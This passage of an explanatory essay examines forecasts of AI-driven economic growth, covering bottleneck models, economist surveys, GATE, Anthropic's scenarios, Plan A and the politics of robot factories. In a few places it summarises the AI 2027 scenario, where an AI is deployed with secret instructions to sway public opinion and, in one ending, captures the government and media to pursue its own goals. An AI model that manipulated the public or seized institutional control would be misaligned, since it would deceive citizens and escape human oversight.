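Robots wouldn't have to do every job for industry to grow quickly, though. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may keep for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. A steelworks needs electricians and perhaps negotiators, but not athletes or kindergarten teachers. If robots could do everything that goes into making robots, the zones in *AI 2027* could keep doubling however slowly kindergartens improved. The weak-link argument is therefore much stronger against 30% growth in total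 GDP, which includes services such as kindergartens, than against fast growth in the number of factories.

Even a permanent weak link would allow a long boom. Suppose that 95% of work becomes free, the rest never does, and everyone moves to what remains. With fixed proportions, as in the bakery, output rises 20-fold. The growth rate depends on how long this takes:

| Time taken to automate 95% of work | Average growth per year |
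|---|---|
| 10 years | 35% |
| 20 years | 16% |
| 30 years | 10.5% |
| 50 years | 6% |

Growth then falls back to the pace of the remaining 5%. So the speed of automation matters at least as much as whether it is ever complete. Most of the gain also comes late. Automating the first half of all work doubles output, and so does going from 90% to 95%. Jones therefore argues that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The calculation treats automated work as free, an assumption that fits software better than steelmaking, which requires building machines first.

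The strongest criticism of Jones and Tonetti's timing is that their model doesn't let anyone direct research at a bottleneck. New ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that companies would concentrate their research on whichever tasks were holding them back, because that would be most profitable. He also suggests adding digital workers to the model, because companies could increase their number much faster than the human population grows. He concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. A strong incentive also isn't always enough, since construction companies have had good reasons to automate for decades, with modest results.

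Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written by a blogger who heard Jones speak, gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and so predicts at least 30% by then. Both accept that bottlenecks matter and disagree mainly about how long these will last.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

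For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They forecast the US economy, first without any assumption about AI and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

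In the rapid scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It can do years of research in months or days, outperform all freelance software engineers and write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory anywhere. The scenario requires AI to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but it doesn't require companies to have adopted it. The paper's summary adds that AI can act as a highly competent chief executive and that robots can do all the work in autonomous factories.

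Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. The survey closed before the wave of AI results in mathematics later in 2026, so some of them might now give a higher figure. Their growth forecasts are more surprising, because they already assume that the scenario has come true:

| Median forecast of annual US growth in the rapid scenario | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
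| AI industry and policy experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists expected annual growth of 2.5% in both periods when they did not assume any scenario. The institute calculated that annual growth of 3.5% instead would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050. Growth of 30% a year for twenty years would make it 190 times its starting size.

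Timing explains part of the gap. AI doesn't reach the abilities in the scenario until 2030, so it could hardly have transformed the economy before then. But this doesn't explain the forecast for 2045–49, when companies would have had at least 15 years to use the technology. For that period, economists mentioned the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, and wars. Some expected enough people to stop working to hurt GDP. Also, AI in the scenario is better at "most" tasks, not all of them, so the remaining tasks could still hold back growth.

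Several economists also argued that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary technology, but robots that can do nearly all factory work have no precedent either. If such robots were as cheap as human workers in 2030, Binder's simulations suggest that the economy could double in 5 to 12 years, even with modest outside investment. For growth to be only 3.5% fifteen years later, something would have to keep owners from building more robots, such as regulation, a shortage of materials or tasks that still require people. The published reasons include possible obstacles but don't show that any of them would be strong enough to keep growth that low.

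The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts were. Economists gave an 80% chance that growth in 2045–49 would be between 1% and 7%, and some of the AI experts forecast well over 10%. The sample isn't ideal, since only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists whose answers the researchers used came from the group of famous economists they had tried to recruit. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for this made little difference.

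Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI will improve, so better AI wouldn't by itself settle the argument. Published estimates differ even more widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts that AI will add from 0.07 to 30 percentage points to annual growth. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. His estimate is low mainly because he was considering AI much like that of 2023, so it has little bearing on a world with superintelligence.

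### Models that combine weak links with fast growth

Jones is also a co-author of a set of economic scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026. In this model AI takes over or assists with a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere. Korinek and colleagues ran it with three sets of assumptions about AI in 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
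|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the three cases and say that nobody can yet rule any of them out. They compare the extreme case with forecasts of growth after AGI, including *AI 2027*. The comparison covers only part of that story, because the model assumes that AI affects only cognitive work and leaves out rapid progress in robotics. The million new robots a month in *AI 2027* would add to the growth in the model. The extreme case therefore shows that growth can reach 15% despite weak links and without a robot boom, provided that AI spreads as quickly as that case assumes.

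This growth also requires a great deal of building. By 2030 the economy has 56% more capital than it would have had without AI, much of it presumably data centres. GDP is 32% higher. It would be only 21% higher if companies found it harder to add capital, and 43% higher if they could add as much as they liked at today's cost.

AI barely speeds up the discovery of new ideas in this model. Even in the extreme case, the stock of ideas grows by 2.0% a year instead of 1.7%, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take time to accumulate. That is far less than the tenfold speed-up in all three forecasts. Korinek and colleagues warn that their figure is probably too low, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

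Other models produce explosive growth. *GATE* (2025), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, describes an economy in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Although tasks depend on one another in this model too, growth during automation rises to 2–20 times its recent rate of 3% a year, or 6–60%, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*. With the standard settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

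Growth in GATE is so fast partly because investment in the model is so high. The model's imaginary planner chooses whatever investment is best for households in the long run, and would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Real investors spend a small fraction of that. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that when the model also included uncertainty for investors, difficulties in moving workers between jobs and benefits that AI developers can't capture, growth was 12% at the point where AI had automated 40% of tasks. That would still match the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

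GATE also assumes that automation depends mainly on computing power, which fits office work better than bricklaying. It is good evidence that an economy can have weak links and still grow very fast, but the dates it predicts are much less reliable.

### The evidence so far and what GDP leaves out

US growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, so even the 3.3% that economists forecast for the rapid scenario would be a noticeable rise. Karger and colleagues conclude from earlier research that AI may already be affecting some groups of workers, but its effect on the whole economy is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. One study they cite found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Another found a similar fall in Denmark, but the fall was no larger at companies that had adopted AI.

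One would expect a small effect at this stage. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do about 14% of all work and that people used it for about a tenth of that work. AI was therefore used for about 1.4% of all tasks, compared with 30% in their extreme scenario for 2030.

None of this favors one forecast over another yet, because nearly all the differences between Anthropic's three scenarios appear after 2027, and in *AI 2027* GDP starts growing rapidly only when superintelligence arrives.

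GDP growth could also understate the change when it comes. An industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate, so the faster AI lowers the price of a product, the less further growth in its output adds to GDP. If software makes up 2% of the economy and its output doubles in a year, that adds about two percentage points to GDP growth. But if its price falls by three-quarters at the same time, people spend half as much on it, so its share drops to about 1% and the next doubling adds only about one point.

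Better AI advice could improve many people's lives without showing up in GDP growth. Someone who asks a free chatbot for help with a tax return instead of paying an accountant gets the same service, but GDP falls by the accountant's fee. Korinek and colleagues leave such household uses out of their model because most of them lie outside GDP.

Robot factories would be much more likely to show up in GDP, because statisticians count new plants and machines as investment. Some survey respondents wondered, though, whether production in space would count towards US GDP, or whether the United States would still exist.

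## Whether governments and the public would allow such a fast build-up

Robot factories need land, electricity, water and somewhere to put their waste, so opponents have many chances to block them. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* remove most of those chances. Whether real governments would create such zones depends on how much they fear rival countries and their own voters.

### Fear of falling behind

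Most Americans in *AI 2027* don't want the build-up. After a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that OpenBrain's AI may be out of control, 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, and many members of Congress want to stop it. In the slowdown ending, the United States announces its zones in February 2028. By the presidential primaries a month later, voters mostly want AI to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval rating is about −20%. The candidates promise to be tough on the company's leaders but also to win the race with China, and the zones go ahead.

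Public approval comes later, partly through AI's influence. In May, the government releases a smaller superhuman AI with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. A peace treaty and a well-managed economy then make the administration popular. In the race ending, the AI has captured the government and the media by early 2030, so it easily gets permission to build where people live, which *AI 2027* acknowledges would have met resistance earlier.

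The scenario therefore requires governments to override public opposition to robot factories for a few months, until AI can win people over. Overriding opposition for that long is fairly plausible in an arms race, since many planning disputes take longer, although a court can halt a project at once. Winning people over depends on AI being extremely persuasive and on officials being willing to use it for this.

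Aschenbrenner explains why officials might take the risk. In his chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that growth could reach tens of percent a year and that the leading countries' GDP would "trounce" everyone else's within a decade at most. If two economies started at the same size and one grew 30% a year while the other grew 3%, the first would be about ten times as large after ten years. Its factories could also make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

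He concedes that many frictions could slow the build-up, but he expects regulation to matter less in military production than elsewhere. That exception would be hard to keep narrow, because a drone factory needs motors, chips, steel and electricity, and a government in a hurry would have to relax the rules for those suppliers too. The rules for hospitals and law firms could stay in place. Heavy industry might then grow very fast while most of what people buy changed slowly.

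Fear of a rival can also make a government want to slow down. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China falls three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. Most of the American public supports talks, but the president refuses because America is winning. A leader less sure of winning, or more afraid of losing control of the AI, might accept. A race can justify suspending the rules only if both sides are racing, which is less certain because China hasn't nationalised its AI research as the scenario predicted.

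Amodei expects a well-behaved AI to respect the law, and he doesn't think it would be ethical to force people to accept its benefits. He worries that some people will refuse them, but suspects their resistance will fade. He writes that movements against technology have usually been "more bark than bite" because most people adopt useful products in the end. The technologies that opponents do hold back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions.

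A robot factory is much more like a nuclear power station than a mobile phone, because a town can refuse to host it. Household robots are more like phones, since people can buy them without their neighbours' permission. Amodei's distinction therefore suggests that opposition would slow the building of factories more than the spread of their products. People in a country that refused the factories might import the robots instead, and their government would then have to decide whether to accept depending on foreign industry.

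### What a planner would have to know

Even if governments and the public allow the build-up, someone has to decide what to build. In *AI 2027*, an AI decides this as central planner of the zones. Amodei's doubts about such planning concern the socialist calculation problem, which economists have debated for a century. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned all the factories couldn't tell which methods of production were wasteful, because machines and materials would have no prices if nobody bought and sold them.

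Suppose a robot's frame takes either 30 kg of steel or 12 kg of aluminium. The weights don't show which is less wasteful, because that depends on what else people could do with each metal. If steel costs $0.80 a kilogram and aluminium costs $2.50, the frames cost $24 and $30, so the manufacturer uses steel. If aluminium falls below $2 a kilogram, the manufacturer switches, without knowing whether the price fell because of a new smelter or because aircraft makers are buying less. A planner without prices would have to compare all the possible uses of both metals.

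Part of this is arithmetic, which computers do well. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to calculate the best plan from a list of available materials and production methods. His technique also gives each material a kind of price, equal to how much more the economy could produce with one more unit of it. A powerful AI could do these calculations for a huge number of products.

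Friedrich Hayek raised a harder objection in 1945 when he argued that nobody has all the information a central planner would need. A foreman may know that one machine overheats in the afternoon, and a shopper may not know what a coat is worth to her until she sees it next to another one. In a market, people act on what they know, and prices change as a result. Amodei thinks governments shouldn't hand over economic policy to an AI planner even if it could do the job. He is more hopeful about "AI finance ministers and central bankers" that would make a few big decisions well, such as whether to promote exports.

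Brynjolfsson challenges Hayek directly with the examples of Walmart and Uber, which may understand consumers better than a decentralised process could. Amodei notes that economists may have to revise Hayek's view of who has the best local knowledge. Uber, for example, can see where thousands of people want to go at the same moment, which no individual driver can. But Uber also learns what a ride is worth by changing the fare and watching who still books, and markets still set the prices of cars and fuel. Its success is better evidence that a central planner can use prices well than that it can do without them.

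The planner in the zones would know much of what Hayek's foreman knows, because it watches every worker. It would know less about what consumers want, but this hardly matters while it is mostly building factories. From 1943, the US government directed much of its war production by allocating only steel, copper and aluminium. The Soviet Union built steelworks quickly for decades while its shops ran short of ordinary goods. The calculation problem therefore gives little reason to expect a planned boom to start slowly, but more reason to doubt that it would serve people well.

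Planning would also get harder over time. At first the planner can look up what copper costs outside the zones. Once the robot economy is much larger than the human one and hardly trades with it, the planner can learn very little from outside prices and has to work out the value of everything itself. In the race ending, the AI is pursuing its own goals by then, so it doesn't need to know what people would like to buy. An AI working for people would still have to find out, most simply by giving them money and letting them choose.

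### A plan that limits growth to one doubling a year

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It recommends what governments should do and doesn't predict that they will do it. In its story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. In the mid-2030s they would pause AI development at the level of top human geniuses and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

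The economy booms anyway:

| Year | What happens in the plan |
|---|---|
| 2032–33 | GDP grows by about 85% a year |
| 2033 | A "citizen's dividend" begins at $25,000 per person per year |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives |

The growth and employment figures come from Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarised the plan alongside an interview with Kokotajlo. At 85% growth a year, the whole economy doubles every 13.5 months, almost as fast as the zones in *AI 2027*, but without superintelligence. Governments then use a cap-and-trade system to limit growth to one doubling a year. They fix the total amount of computing power, and companies trade the right to use it.

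According to a footnote in the scenario, which a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s and would grow more without the negotiated limits on AI and robot production. That is an average of 70% a year. If growth were fairly ordinary in the first two years, it would have to average more than 90% in the other eight, so the world economy would be close to the limit nearly all the time.

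The dividend is harder to reconcile with these figures. It rises 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles at most once a year can only quadruple. At $1.6 million, it would be about 18 times what the United States now produces per person. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the dividend is pegged to computing power and that the dollar amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation. The dollar amounts may therefore mostly reflect how the team corrects for falling prices, and they are a poor guide to how many houses or haircuts people could afford.

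Alexander would limit growth because unequal growth could start another arms race. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow ninefold in ten years. To enforce the rules, governments would confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all sides monitor. This would also keep a "200-story-tall nano-assembly plant" away from people's homes. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, governments use special economic zones to escape the rules.

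This argument justifies equal growth but not any particular speed, since a limit of 20% a year would preserve the balance of power just as well. Alexander argues that the delay in AI shouldn't last more than a decade or two, because agreements tend to collapse (the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years) and because a country could use hidden chips to build superintelligence in secret. But governments could in principle accept slower growth during that delay. Slower growth might make it harder to keep public support, since the boom pays for the dividend.

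Amodei thought the pace in his 2024 essay was already close to the most society could absorb, and an economy that doubles every year would change much faster. Rodriguez and Cox report that the social upheaval could be "bewildering and scary" even though people's material needs would be more than met. Kokotajlo told them that social change would be slower than the speed of AI suggests, because people still think at human speed, but that AI assistants would help people keep up. He and Amodei may therefore disagree more about how much change money and good advice can make bearable than about human nature.

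Plan A shows that the *AI 2027* team thinks explosive growth is possible without superintelligence. The plan's AIs are like human experts, only cheaper and faster, and their number doubles once or twice a year. Binder also found very fast growth without superintelligence, but the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected only about 3.5% a year even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. The plan's growth figures come from the team's own economic model, so they are evidence of what the team believes but don't settle that dispute.

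The plan also assumes that governments can choose the pace. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors give only a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Semafor described the plan as reading "a bit like a fairy tale", in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, personal interest and greed. Alexander admits that America makes only good decisions in the story, although other countries behave as selfishly as one would expect.

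One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028, and suggested that a government alarmed by AI companies might take them over. Something similar happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, when the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American rivals to OpenBrain. Nationalised companies wouldn't necessarily build more slowly, because a government that owned the AI and feared China might build factories faster than private owners would.

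A limit on computing power would also weaken if better algorithms let each chip do more work. When the AI Futures Project and its critics discussed the plan, one critic argued that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant replied that the plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that about 90% of that progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Robot factories would be easier to police than algorithms because they are large, use a lot of power and need regular deliveries.

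### What governments and voters did in 2025 and 2026

Data centres are the closest test so far, and governments have created mild versions of AI 2027's special economic zones for them. In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, where developers get help with planning permission and electricity connections. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. Neither policy suspends ordinary law, and American developers still usually need approval from local governments and power from a regulated utility.

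Local approval isn't guaranteed. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data-centre project after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The developer then looked for a way to build it outside the city. In November 2025 voters in Georgia replaced two of the five commissioners who regulate the state's electricity prices. The campaign was about rising bills, and data centres were a major issue in it.

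This opposition has delayed projects and moved them elsewhere, but it hasn't stopped the build-up. The largest cloud companies still planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026. Robot factories might be more popular than data centres at first, because the zones in *AI 2027* recruit large numbers of workers at very high pay, while a finished data centre employs few people. That advantage would disappear as robots took over the work. Governments could also face much stronger pressure to allow a fast build-up than they do now, because no country has yet seen a rival's industry double in a year.

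National politics has become less predictable, and Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the prospect for federal AI rules as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which would leave states free to add stricter ones. A build-up on the scale *AI 2027* depicts would need approval from many levels of government, or a national government powerful enough to overrule the others.

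Amodei wants governments to slow AI itself. In September 2026, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, though he added that progress "will still seem fast". In November, he proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this rule.

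Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay, but he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help preserve its lead, though the risks would be just as real. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. By December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. A ten-year delay negotiated with China looks very ambitious when even a three-month wait is this hard to agree on.

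Waits of 90 days between models could considerably lengthen the timeline in *AI 2027*. Agent-5 arrives only about two months after Agent-4, so a 90-day wait between them would more than double the gap. Four such waits would add about a year.

Limits on AI development would delay superintelligence much more than they would slow the factory build-up after it, and might even shorten the time between superintelligence and mass production of robots. Companies would keep building robots, power plants and machine tools while they waited for the next model. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* projects mass production of robots sooner than the race ending does, even though superintelligence comes later. A government that wanted a slower industrial explosion would therefore have to limit factories as well as AI.
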